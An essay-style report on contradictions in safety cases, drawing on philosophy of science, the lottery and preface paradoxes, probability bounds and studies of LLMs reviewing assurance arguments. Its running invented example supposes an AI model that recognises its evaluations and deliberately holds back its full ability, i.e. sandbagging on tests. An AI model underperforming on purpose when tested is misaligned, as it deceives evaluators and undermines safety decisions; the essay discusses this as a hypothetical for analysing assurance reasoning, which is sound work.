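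The cards were tried on two systems. The first is a drone that combines radar, cameras and position signals to avoid other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that several sensors would make detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. The second is a circuit made of DNA that has to register the order of chemical inputs. Its timing limits came from idealised conditions, but the timing drifted in laboratory experiments. In both cases observations contradict a claim, but people had noticed this before anyone filled in a card. The cards mainly add the hidden assumption behind the claim.

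The drone's card also appears to contradict itself. It records avoidance manoeuvres delayed by more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a 2-second limit. A total reaction time of 1.6 seconds would meet that limit, so the entry makes sense only if the 1.5 seconds are added to the normal reaction time, or if the actual delays were longer. Even after a form is filled in, someone still has to check its thresholds and what its entries mean.

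### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read ordinary prose and suggest bridging assumptions, which might make them useful for finding contradictions in safety cases. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many contradictions they find there, or how often they report false ones. The available results come from related tasks.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study in subject matter. Four language models reviewed four assurance cases, a broader class that includes safety cases. The researchers had no agreed list of the true flaws, so they couldn't calculate detection or false-alarm rates. The models sometimes gave useful criticism, but they also referred to parts of the argument that didn't exist, and their ratings agreed at close to chance level. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

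Experts may find it hard to agree on a list of flaws. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two experts' ratings of defeaters that a language model had written for a car's cruise control and a particle accelerator. For the cruise control, the experts gave the same rating to the stated reason for only 42 of 75 defeaters, about what chance would produce. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by Patrick Graydon, who observed that such studies often use "defeater" to mean hazards and failure conditions instead of flaws in reasoning. A model that lists hazards well can still miss contradictions.

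The clearest detection rates are for faults in the structure of an argument. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, took 112 short arguments that people had diagrammed and planted defects in them, such as missing fields and circular support. A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught 93 to 100 per cent of each kind of defect in all three of its attempts. It also flagged 11 of the 112 correct diagrams as defective, and its verdicts on about 6 per cent of the correct diagrams varied when the input was identical. False alarms were more common in diagrams with exceptions, partly because the model classified statements that block an argument as supporting it. This could be a nuisance in a safety case, where defeaters such as B and C block arguments.

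These diagrams had at most ten parts, and none of the planted defects was a contradiction in meaning. Results have been worse on tasks that depend more on meaning. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 looked for quality problems in requirements from a NASA challenge and wrongly flagged roughly 8 to 21 per cent of the sound ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could find contradictions within ten privacy policies. Between 9 and 26 per cent of the contradictions they reported were real, depending on the model and prompt. The models found some real contradictions that specialised tools had missed, but how many they overlooked is unknown because there was no complete list to check against.

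When real conflicts are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged pairs don't conflict. Suppose a safety case yields 1,000 pairs of claims, five of which conflict, and a model catches all five but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Reviewers will then have about 20 false alarms for every real conflict. They may still find the model useful, since checking roughly 100 flagged pairs is easier than checking all 1,000, but a flag alone doesn't show that two claims conflict.

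Bąba and Chudziak suggest running exact checks first, because they are fast and always give the same answer, then using language models only for questions those checks can't settle, and leaving whatever is still open to people. In a safety case, ordinary software would find broken references and circular support, and a solver would test the claims that someone has formalised. A language model could then propose bridging assumptions and flag groups of claims that might conflict, including groups of three or more. A person who knows the system would still have to check that the versions, settings, periods, thresholds and meanings match before calling any group a conflict.

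## Acceptance by a community and logical consistency

Suppose the safety board has made all these checks on the invented example and found that A, B and C do conflict. A developer who still wants a signature could answer that a community can accept inconsistent claims together, since physicists accept two theories that contradict each other. The vocabulary for this answer comes from scientonomy, a small field whose members look for general laws of how scientific communities come to accept and reject theories.

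### The law of compatibility

Hakob Barseghyan published the theory at the centre of scientonomy in 2015. *The Laws of Scientific Change*, a textbook chapter he wrote with colleagues and published by eCampusOntario, summarises it. A community's "mosaic" consists of the theories it accepts and the methods it uses at a given time. Methods are the expectations, often unwritten, by which members judge theories. According to the law of compatibility, all the elements of a mosaic are compatible at every moment. Two elements are compatible if they can exist in the same mosaic, whether or not they are logically consistent. The same two theories may therefore be compatible in one community and incompatible in another.

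Compatibility criteria are the part of a community's method that determines which theories it can accept together. On Barseghyan's theory, they follow from what the community already accepts, as all its other standards do. eCampusOntario illustrates this with drug trials. Once researchers accepted that patients can improve just because they believe they are getting medicine, they began to expect trials to give the control group a placebo. Likewise, a community's beliefs about how reliable its theories are should determine how much contradiction it will tolerate.

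Fraser and Sarwar (2018), in *A Compatibility Law and the Classification of Theory Change*, showed that the law follows from the definition of compatibility. If two theories are in the same mosaic, then they can be in the same mosaic, so no historical discovery could refute the law. They proposed keeping it as a corollary and replacing it with a law that has some empirical content. Under the new law, a pair of elements becomes compatible if it satisfies the community's compatibility criteria and incompatible if it fails them. If the assessment is inconclusive, the pair may become compatible, become incompatible or stay undecided.

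They also describe compatibility as binary, reflexive and symmetric. It holds between two elements, every element is compatible with itself, and if X is compatible with Y, then Y is compatible with X. They add that it is transitive only within a mosaic. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. Compatibility in general is not transitive. "The bridge is blue" is compatible with "it rained on Monday", which is compatible with "the bridge is red", but no sensible community would accept both colours. Within a single mosaic, transitivity is trivial because every element is compatible with every other.

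According to eCampusOntario, the wider field of history and philosophy of science has not accepted this theory, and most individual historians and philosophers who take a side doubt that a general theory of scientific change is possible. Earlier attempts failed partly because they assumed a single, unchanging scientific method. But the developer's defence can do without Barseghyan's laws, because it depends only on the weaker claim that respectable communities sometimes have good reason to accept theories that contradict each other.

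### Mathematics and physics

Mathematicians and others in the formal sciences accept a proposition only if someone has proved it, and they take whatever they have proved to be true without qualification. Contradictory propositions can't both be true, so these communities can't accept both, and inconsistent theories are always incompatible for them.

Physicists accept both quantum mechanics, which they use mainly for very small things, and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which they use mainly for very massive ones. The two theories contradict each other about anything that is both very small and very massive, such as the singularity inside a black hole. eCampusOntario explains that physicists keep both because they regard their theories as good approximations at best and think that contradictory statements can both be approximately true. For example, "The town has 10,000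 inhabitants" contradicts "the town has 10,100 inhabitants", but if the true figure is 10,050, both are close.

A community can tolerate some contradictions and reject others, for example by allowing them only between theories about very different scales, or only between a theory and some of the data. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, but they kept the theory for another 60 years, until general relativity replaced it.

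### What makes the physicists' tolerance reasonable

Fallibility alone would excuse far too much, since every empirical theory is fallible. The physicists have better reasons.

Often they can say how large the error is. Mosterín (2011), in *The Role of Consistency in Empirical Science*, describes an older conflict, between Newton's mechanics and Einstein's special relativity. In Newton's mechanics, an event happens at the same time for a moving observer as for one at rest, so *t*′ = *t*. In special relativity, the two times are related by

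*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *v* is the observer's speed, *x* is the position of the event and *c* is the speed of light. The two formulas can't both be exactly right. But at an airliner's speed of 250 metres per second, the square root differs from 1 by only about one part in three trillion, and the *vx*/*c*² term is tiny as well. An engineer who uses Newton's version for an aircraft knows that it is false and also knows that the error won't matter.

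Physicists have not yet agreed on a theory to replace quantum mechanics and general relativity, so they can't compare the two with it in this way. They can still compare forces. Mosterín notes that the electrical attraction between the proton and the electron in a hydrogen atom is almost 10⁴⁰ times as strong as the gravitational attraction between them. A particle physicist can safely ignore gravity, and a cosmologist studying galaxies can generally ignore quantum effects. In practice, physicists don't use the two theories together, so the contradiction rarely troubles them.

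Black holes are an exception because they squeeze an enormous mass into a tiny space, so physicists need both theories to describe them. According to Mosterín, physicists feel quite uncomfortable in such cases, and their wish to escape the contradiction drives the search for a quantum theory of gravity. They treat what happens at the singularity as an open problem rather than choosing whichever theory gives the answer they would like.

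People can also be very exact about which inferences to avoid. Bueno (2017), in *Scientific Pluralism, Consistency Preservation, and Inconsistency Toleration*, takes an example from early calculus, which used "infinitesimals", positive quantities smaller than any ordinary number. A simple version of his example is to find the slope of the curve *x*² by adding an infinitesimal ε to *x*:

((*x* + ε)² − *x*²) / ε = 2*x* + ε

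Dividing by ε is valid only if ε is not zero. The next step was to drop the remaining ε as though it were zero, which leaves 2*x*, the correct answer. But anyone who can treat ε as zero or nonzero at will can also prove that 1 = 2. Treating ε as zero gives 1 × ε = 2 × ε, and then treating it as nonzero allows dividing both sides by it. Mathematicians had to know which steps to avoid, and Leibniz drew up rules of differentiation that didn't mention infinitesimals.

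Paul Dirac's delta function is zero everywhere except at a single point, yet the area under it is 1, which is impossible for an ordinary function. Dirac wrote that it should be used only in certain simple expressions where it was obvious that no inconsistency could arise.

### Whether scientists accept the whole set

Some philosophers deny that scientists ever accept an inconsistent set of claims as a whole. Davey (2014), in *Can good science be logically inconsistent?*, argues that the usual case studies don't support any interesting departure from the traditional view that good science is consistent. Martínez-Ordaz (2017), in *Holism, Inconsistency Toleration and Inconsistencies between Theory and Observation*, explains Davey's argument that when scientists discover a contradiction, they stop trusting the part of the theory that causes it and keep using a well-confirmed, consistent part.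 If they can't separate the two parts, Davey argues, they should abandon the theory.

Martínez-Ordaz objects that scientists can't always separate the statements they trust from those they don't, because they use a theory's statements together, and that they sometimes keep using a theory they know to be inconsistent. The invented example has a similar difficulty. Because A, B and C form a smallest conflicting set, the board can't determine by logic alone which of them to stop trusting. A cautious board could still follow Davey by relying on none of the three and basing T entirely on E.

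Vickers, in *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, thinks it is a mistake to spend much time asking whether a theory is inconsistent, because people disagree about what belongs to the theory. Philosophers often cite Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus without giving off light. According to classical electrodynamics, a circling charge must give off light, so the electrons would lose energy and fall into the nucleus. Many philosophers have therefore called the model inconsistent, but the physicist Ernest Rutherford called it consistent in 1923. Bueno also thinks Bohr avoided the contradiction, because Bohr applied electrodynamics only to an atom's transitions between stable states and denied that it described the stable states themselves.

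Vickers would rather ask which statements conflict and how scientists are committed to them. Something has to change if scientists regard all the conflicting statements as serious candidates for the truth, but probably not if the statements are idealisations, meaning simplifications that everyone knows to be false. In *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, Vickers examined eight supposed examples of inconsistent theories and concluded that most were inconsistent only in reconstructions that depart too far from the history.

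This is a good question to put to a safety team. In the invented example, the developer offers A as a finding about its tests, and whoever reports B also offers it as a finding. C might be a simplification. If so, the team should restate it with its exceptions, and the contradiction may disappear. If the team really means all three, on Vickers's view something has to change.

Mosterín thinks that scientists who discover a contradiction want to resolve it rather than live with it. Bueno is more willing to say that science contains contradictions, but he too suggests restricting the domains of theories and eventually doing without the troublesome objects. Logicians have built systems in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, but he doubts that scientists reason in them. Davey and his critics therefore disagree partly about how to describe the same behaviour. Whoever is right, physics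 is a poor precedent for acting on an unresolved contradiction where it arises.

### What acceptance commits people to

The developer might reply that the board only needs to accept the claims, not believe them. Whether this helps depends on what acceptance means.

For van Fraassen, a scientist who accepts a theory believes that it is right about everything observable, and withholds belief only about things that nobody can observe, such as electrons. Two theories that disagree only about unobservable things could both be acceptable in this sense. But safety claims are mostly about things that people could observe. If A is true, a test that the model couldn't recognise would reveal nothing new, whereas if B and C are true, such a test could reveal more. The board therefore has little room to accept all three in van Fraassen's sense.

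Cohen's definition seems more permissive, since people can adopt a premise without feeling that it is true. However, *Scientific Pluralism and Inconsistency Toleration* (Šešelja, 2017) quotes a fuller version, in which acceptance is a policy about which premises to use when deciding what to do or think "in a particular context". People combine the premises they use for a decision, so if the board takes A, B and C as premises for one decision, it can conclude both that the tests brought out the model's full ability and that they didn't. Since people choose what they accept, acceptance arguably calls for a stricter standard of consistency than belief.

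Bratman's point that people can accept a claim for one purpose and not for another can resolve some conflicts between claims. An engineer may assume the heaviest likely load when she decides how thick a beam should be, and an average load when she predicts how far it will sag on an ordinary day. These assumptions would contradict each other if she meant both as statements about the same day, but she uses them for different purposes. The board, however, is making a single decision about signing T, and B and C bear on that decision, so it can't assign them to another context merely because they are inconvenient.

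Šešelja compares several attitudes that scientists can take towards a claim, including some described by Nicholas Rescher, by Newton da Costa and Steven French, and by Hugh Lacey. She asks how much contradiction each attitude allows, first on the assumption that every science should eventually arrive at a single complete account of its subject:

| Attitude | What it involves | Room for contradictory claims |
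|---|---|---|
| Thinking a claim worth pursuing | Working on it to see where it leads | Yes |
| Provisional acceptance (Rescher) | Using it for now, in the hope of sorting out conflicts later | Yes, if nobody joins the claims in one context |
| Acceptance as if true (da Costa and French) | Using it as a basis for further investigation | Yes, within a limited domain where it works |
| Endorsement (Lacey) | Acting on it after weighing the harm if it is false | Depends on the domain and the possible harm |
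| Sound acceptance (Lacey) | Treating it as settled | Usually none |

Signing T is closest to what Lacey calls endorsement. Someone who endorses a claim has considered what would follow if it were false, and treats the evidence as strong enough that nobody should object to acting on the claim for lack of evidence. Šešelja does not object to endorsing both quantum mechanics and relativity, because each is reliable in its own domain and she sees no grave consequences of error.

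Her contrasting example is hormone replacement therapy. In 2002, researchers for the Women's Health Initiative reported that the therapy increased the risk of breast cancer, which contradicted the view that it was a safe treatment after the menopause. Šešelja concludes that this contradiction was intolerable, because women could come to serious harm if the older view was false. A doctor could not have defended accepting the older view when prescribing and the new results when planning research. A safety board whose system could do severe harm is in a similar position.

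### The physicists' conditions applied to safety claims

Some contradictions in safety cases do meet the physicists' conditions. Engineers usually assume that water can't be compressed when they calculate its steady flow through a pipe, but they assume that it can when they calculate the pressure surge after a valve slams shut. A plant's safety case could reasonably contain both calculations. At ten times atmospheric pressure, water shrinks by only about one part in 2,000, which makes no practical difference to steady flow. The two calculations concern different events, and a competent engineer wouldn't use the first assumption to calculate a surge.

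For A, B and C, the developer might start by calling A an approximation and claiming that the tests brought out *nearly* all of the model's ability. The board should then ask how much is missing. Suppose careful experiments showed that recognising a test never lowers a model's score by more than 5 per cent, and that this model would need to score far more than that to be dangerous. The developer could then rewrite A and C with those figures, and they would no longer conflict with B. Without figures, the board learns very little from "nearly", because a model that fails every dangerous task while holding back might pass many of them in use.

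A nineteenth-century dispute about the age of the Earth shows how badly people can misjudge the size of an error. Lord Kelvin calculated from the rate at which rock cools that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, while many geologists and biologists thought it had to be billions of years old. As Mosterín recounts, Kelvin's calculation was correct, but nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within, and even his higher figure was more than a hundred times too small. Calling both estimates approximately true would have hidden the fact that Kelvin's calculation left out a source of heat.

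The direction of the error also matters. Vickers points out that physicists often replace an assumption that might be true with one they believe is false, because it makes the reasoning easier. Safety engineers can do the same on the cautious side. One part of a safety case may assume every user is hostile, while another reports that most are ordinary customers. This contradiction does no harm if the false assumption only makes the system look more dangerous than it is, but an idealisation in the opposite direction could make it look safer than it is.

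The claims would also need separate domains, but A, B and C all concern the same tests of the same model, so there is no scale or setting in which A applies and B and C don't. The developer could draw its own boundary, using A to interpret the test scores and B and C to plan the next round. Bueno warns that such divisions can be ad hoc if people make them only to avoid a contradiction, and that they can lose information where the domains overlap. Physicists have an independent reason to ignore gravity in the atom, since it is so weak there, but the developer's boundary seems to have no purpose except to avoid the conflict. It would also prevent the people interpreting the scores from taking into account that the model may have been holding back, which is what they most need to know.

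Physicists can leave the question of what happens inside a black hole open for decades because few people have to act on the answer. The first line of argument for T depends on the disputed test scores at every step. If the board were as restrained as the physicists, it would draw no conclusion about the model's abilities from those scores until someone had resolved the conflict. It would then have only E to support T.

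Even without contradictions, accepting a scientific theory differs from accepting T. Fraser and Sarwar define an accepted theory as one that people take to be the best available description or prescription of its object. Physicists need some theory of gravity, and a flawed one is more useful than none. In Barseghyan's theory, an accepted theory stays accepted until something replaces it, even if people are unhappy with it. But T is the claim that the system is safe *enough*, and the best available argument for it may still be too weak, so the board can refuse to sign without offering a better one.

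### Testing the claims in pairs

Fraser and Sarwar state both their law and their definition of compatibility criteria in terms of pairs of elements. Criteria that only compare pairs are a poor test for a safety case, however strict they are. Suppose the board adopts the mathematicians' rule and rejects every pair of claims that can't both be true. Every pair drawn from A, B and C passes, so the board could accept all three without breaking its rule.

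The problem is probably less serious for large scientific theories. Quantum mechanics and general relativity each combine many statements, so comparing the two means comparing whole groups of statements. A safety case divides its argument into much smaller claims, and the result of checking those claims in pairs depends on how the argument is divided. If someone merges B and C into the single claim "the model recognises these tests and so doesn't show its full ability in them", the merged claim contradicts A and the pair fails, even though nothing about the model or the tests has changed. A sensible criterion would apply to all the claims that bear on a decision together.

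### What communities do and what they are entitled to do

Barseghyan's laws are meant to describe how communities behave, not to prescribe how they should. Šešelja likewise treats whether scientists reason from contradictions as a historical question, separate from whether, and how, they can do so rationally.

A developer who says that its staff find A, B and C compatible may mean only that they have accepted all three, which nobody disputed. On Fraser and Sarwar's version of compatibility, the statement means that each pair satisfies the criteria the staff use. That is more informative, but the board still has to ask whether the criteria are good. If Barseghyan is right that criteria follow from what a community already accepts, a community can validly derive a lenient criterion from a mistaken belief. For example, staff who are convinced that their tests are roughly right, and that contradictory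 claims can both be roughly right, will easily conclude that the conflict over A is tolerable.

To justify the criterion, the developer would need evidence that decisions made with it turn out well. For example, it could check whether later tests or experience with earlier systems, released despite similar conflicts, exposed dangers that the conflicts had hidden. Physicists have comparable evidence, since each of their two theories has a long record of successful predictions in its own domain. A developer with only a few releases has a much weaker record, and an absence of accidents so far would show little if such accidents are rare. People outside the company would also need a way to check the record.

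## How much confidence a large or conflicting set can carry

A developer whose claims conflict has another defence that doesn't depend on physics. Any large safety case probably contains a mistake somewhere, and the board signs it even though both the authors and the board know this. The developer can argue that if a board may accept 200 claims while suspecting that at least one of them is false, it may also accept A, B and C. Philosophers have studied two puzzles about this kind of acceptance, and the arithmetic behind them shows how different accepting the 200 claims is from accepting A, B and C.

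### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and that we may accept any claim with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so we may accept of each one that it will lose. If we may also combine accepted claims into one, we may accept that every ticket will lose, even though we know that one will win.

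The paradox depends on three principles: a high probability is enough to accept a claim, accepted claims may be joined, and nobody should accept a contradiction. We can't keep all three, even though each looks harmless.

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described a similar problem. An author believes every statement in her new book because she has checked each one. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes, and admits in the preface, that something in this one is false. Both attitudes seem sensible, yet the statements in the book and the admission in the preface can't all be true. Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the whole set is not, so an author who wants a rational set must change some of her beliefs. He conceded that this might be unwelcome and didn't say which beliefs she should change. Makinson (2012), in *Logical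 questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, is more lenient, counting the possibility of rational inconsistent belief among the lessons of the two paradoxes and proposing criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set.

The preface paradox also applies to safety cases. Suppose the authors make 200 carefully reviewed claims in a safety case, then add in a section on limitations that, judging by their earlier safety cases, at least one of the 200 is wrong. Regulators ask for this sort of candour, but the 201 statements can't all be true. The authors could avoid the contradiction by writing that at least one claim is "probably wrong", since all 200 could then still be true. The board would still need to know how far to trust a conclusion that depends on all 200.

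### How doubt adds up

If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their separate probabilities. For 200 claims at 0.99 each, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. At 0.999 each, it is about 0.82. With 459 claims at 0.99 each, the probability that at least one is false is also 0.99. A board that accepted every statement with a probability of at least 0.99 would then have to accept all 459 claims and also the statement that at least one of them is false.

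Claims in a real safety case are seldom independent, but there is a limit that holds anyway. Call the probability that a claim is false the doubt about it. Adams and Levine state the theorem that the doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument can't exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. The reason is simple. A set of claims fails to be true together only if at least one of them is false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, because the sum counts some cases more than once. For *n* claims with doubts *d*₁ to *d*ₙ:

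**doubt that all are true ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ**

We can add numbers to a weather example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability*. Suppose I am 90 per cent sure that I will get wet if it rains tomorrow, and 80 per cent sure that it will rain. My doubts about the two premises add up to 30 per cent, so I should be at least 70 per cent sure that I will get wet, however the premises are related.

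The next table shows how much the relation between the claims can matter:

| Claims | Confidence in each | All true, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.999 |

The lowest figures apply when errors overlap as little as possible, as in the lottery, where exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. The highest apply when the claims are either all true or all false, for example because they all rely on one measuring instrument.

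A shared instrument may therefore make it more likely that everything is right, but it also means that discovering one fault can undermine much of the argument. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, took up the problem after a real case in which engineers learned that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration after the safety case had been issued. The usual tree diagram doesn't show when different branches depend on the same equipment or people. In an example safety case for a train control system, Hobbs and colleagues labelled each piece of evidence with the people who had produced and approved it and the equipment they had used. Their program flagged that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut the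 calculated confidence in the top claim by about two-thirds.

A board should usually be more confident in the top claim than in every claim being true. In the invented example, T follows from E alone, so if the doubt about E is 0.05, T has a probability of at least 0.95 even if A is false. The board should add up the doubts only along a line of argument that would be enough by itself. Short lines have an advantage because, as Adams and Levine point out, two, three or four fairly probable premises are unlikely to lead to a very improbable conclusion, whereas the lottery needs a great many premises.

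### What a conflict does to confidence

If claims are inconsistent, the probability that they are all true is zero, so the doubt on the left of the formula is 1. The separate doubts must then add up to at least 1. In a set of *n* claims, at least one must therefore have a doubt of 1/*n* or more, which means its probability is at most 1 − 1/*n*.

A board can give A, B and C a probability of two-thirds each, but it can't go above that limit for all three at once. It reaches the limit by giving a probability of one-third to each of the three situations in which exactly one claim is false.

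Suppose the board is 90 per cent sure that the model recognises the tests (B) and 80 per cent sure that a model that recognises tests doesn't show its full ability in them (C). The doubts about B and C are 0.1 and 0.2. The doubt about A must be at least 0.7, so the board can be at most 30 per cent sure that the tests brought out the model's full ability. The first line of argument for T needs A, so the chance that everything in that line is true is also at most 30 per cent.

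This calculation doesn't show that A is the claim to give up. If the board had started with strong evidence for A and B and given each 0.9, it could have given C no more than 0.2.

A developer might remove the contradiction by reading C as a tendency, so that models that recognise tests hold back in 80 per cent of cases, but this would not make A more credible. Suppose the board has no reason to think this model unusual. If the model recognises the tests, the probability of A is 0.2. If it doesn't, the probability of A is at most 1. With B at 0.9, the overall probability of A is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

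Large conflicts are easier to overlook because every claim in them can be very probable. If a board accepts any claim with a confidence of at least 0.95, it can't accept a conflict among fewer than 20 claims, provided its figures are consistent with the rules of probability. At 0.99, the smallest conflict it could accept has 100 claims. A board that accepts a conflict among three claims at either threshold has made a mistake in at least one of its figures.

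Logicians have turned this limit into a measure of how inconsistent a set is. Thimm (2015), in *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement*, describes several such measures, including one by Knight. Knight's measure is 1 − *x*, where *x* is the highest number such that some assignment of probabilities gives every claim in the set at least *x*. A consistent set scores 0, because all its claims could have probability 1. A claim and its negation score 1/2, and A, B and C score 1/3. The lottery, with 1,000 claims that a ticket will lose and one that some ticket will win, scores only 1/1,001, so it is very nearly consistent by this measure.

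The score is a poor guide to danger, though. It doesn't reflect what the claims are about or whether the top claim depends on them. Merging B and C into one claim also raises it from 1/3 to 1/2. Another measure in Thimm's paper likewise rates a conflict among many claims as milder than one among few, because it is less obvious. A safety reviewer might consider the less obvious conflict worse, since people are more likely to miss it.

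### Whether a board may join the claims it accepts

Kyburg resolved the lottery paradox by rejecting the rule that accepted claims can always be joined into a single accepted claim. On his view, we may accept of each ticket that it will lose without being entitled to accept that they all will. Under a similar rule in *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013), one accepts any statement whose probability exceeds one minus a small chosen margin of error, and tolerates the possibility that the accepted statements are inconsistent. Richard Foley similarly holds that believing a claim means being confident enough in it, so someone who writes a long book can rationally have inconsistent beliefs. David Christensen holds that logic governs our degrees of confidence through the rules of probability, but doesn't also require our all-or-nothing beliefs to be consistent.

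Refusing to join accepted claims does more harm in a safety case than in a history book. A reader can use one statement in a history book and ignore the rest, but a safety argument works by joining claims. The first line of argument for T depends on all three of its claims being true. A board that accepts each claim separately but refuses to join them can't use that argument. It would have to estimate the probability that all three are true, which means adding up the doubts again. Makinson's later paper partly restores joining as what he calls a "lossy" rule, and adding up the doubts is one simple way to track the loss at each step.

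Other philosophers require accepted claims to be consistent, so they accept fewer of them. John Pollock argued that in the lottery, the reasons for expecting each ticket to lose defeat one another, because they are equally good and together contradict our knowledge that one ticket will win. We should therefore accept none of the conclusions. By the same reasoning, if the evidence for A, B and C were equally strong, the board should accept none of the three.

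Hannes Leitgeb requires acceptance to be stable, which means roughly that a claim we accept must stay more probable than not whenever we learn something compatible with it. "Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test. We might learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, which is compatible with ticket 1 losing but lowers its probability to one half. On the preface paradox, Leitgeb suggests that an author who publishes a long book is committed only to the claim that the vast majority of its statements are true. That seems fair to historians, but a safety board can't make much use of it, because the one false claim in 200 might be one that the whole argument depends on.

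Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson would replace consistency with a weaker requirement. A set of opinions passes their test unless another set of opinions about the same claims would be at least as accurate whatever the facts, and more accurate in some cases. Accepting A, B and C passes this test. If exactly one is false, the board gets two right and one wrong. Rejecting A would improve this result if A is the false claim, but worsen it if B or C is.

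That result depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose accepting a true claim earns one point, accepting a false one loses *w* points, and suspending judgement scores nothing. At most two of the three claims can be true, so accepting all of them earns at most 2 − *w*. If *w* is greater than 2, the board would do better to accept none than all three, whatever the facts are. When *w* is exactly 2, accepting a claim raises the expected score only if its probability is above two-thirds, the same limit as before. Few safety boards would set *w* as low as 2.

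### An error somewhere and a conflict among three claims

A conflict among A, B and C affects confidence in the separate claims very differently than a mistake somewhere among 200 claims does, but the developer's defence relies on treating them as the same problem.

If a board is 99 per cent sure of each of 200 independent claims and then learns that at least one is false, its confidence in each falls only from 0.99 to about 0.988, because any of the 200 could be the false one. If instead it is 99 per cent sure of each of three independent claims and learns that they can't all be true, its confidence in each falls to about 0.66. In both cases, the new doubt about each claim is the original doubt, 0.01, divided by the prior probability that at least one claim in the set is false. That probability was already 0.87 for the 200 claims, so learning that one is false changes little, but it was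 only 0.03 for the three.

The board can also act on a conflict among named claims. If it knows only that at least one of 200 claims is wrong, dropping any particular one would almost certainly remove a true claim. It can still order more checking or look for a second line of argument that doesn't rely on the same evidence. If it knows that A, B and C conflict, it knows which teams to call in, and a test that the model can't recognise might settle the matter. A general admission of error doesn't answer a specific conflict, just as an author can't answer a contradiction between pages 40 and 212 of her book by saying that her preface admitted there would be mistakes.

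Unlocated errors can still do harm. If an argument needs 200 independent claims to be true, and each has a 0.99 probability of being true, there is only a 13 per cent chance that all of them are. Being candid in a limitations section doesn't raise that chance. Resolving a known conflict can sometimes wait, if no line of argument for the top claim uses any of the claims involved.

### Putting a number on a safety case

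Researchers have proposed many ways to combine the doubts in a whole safety case into one figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve of them for NASA. They repeated the proposers' own examples where they could, then changed the examples slightly to see whether the answers stayed plausible. For nine of the twelve, they found a case where the answer was implausible. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no example they could repeat and the third's example gave no fair basis for a variation.

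In six of the nine, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence. In one technique, assessors score how far each piece of evidence is sufficient and how far it is insufficient, and the rest counts as uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and made the evidence about one of them very bad, with a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.90. The claim that the developers had dealt with every hazard still scored 0.77 for sufficiency, which counts as acceptable under the technique. This result is hard to defend, even though the scores aren't ordinary probabilities, because the claim that every hazard has been dealt with can't be more probable than the claim that the one with the worst evidence has been.

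They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, and the sufficiency of the top claim fell from 0.77 to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. With another technique, they lowered confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. Someone almost certain that the list was incomplete would hardly be 86 per cent sure that the system was safe.

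The proposers had little evidence for their techniques. The most direct was a survey of 21 safety experts and an experiment with 31 students, whose answers also helped to set the technique's parameters. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether a critical system goes into service until research shows that the figures they produce are trustworthy. They suggested checking whether different assessors get similar figures for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system get similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. They left open whether the underlying theories of probability were sound.

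In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) suspect that the techniques failed because they combined judging whether an argument is sound with judging how confident it should make us. In Assurance 2.0, people first make a yes-or-no decision about whether the argument is sound, including whether its evidence is strong enough, and only then attach probabilities. For claims that must all hold, Bloomfield and Rushby offer two calculations, multiplying the probabilities or adding the doubts, and expect a reasonable estimate to fall between the results.

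This order would have kept the bad evidence about one hazard from being lost in an average, because an argument with such a premise isn't sound and gets no figure. The first line of argument for T also gets no figure while B and C stand against A. But the reply is still only an argument, because Bloomfield and Rushby report no results. They say they intend to try Graydon and Holloway's examples when their software is ready.

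Their software also lets a team give conflicting claims high confidence. While an argument still has open defeaters, a strict assessor would give a challenged claim zero confidence, which would make the total zero too. The software therefore lets people set the claim's confidence by hand, and they may leave it unchanged. A team could keep A at 0.95 even with B at 0.9 and C at 0.8 attached to it as well-supported defeaters. No consistent assignment of probabilities allows those three figures, so someone should compare them before reading the total.

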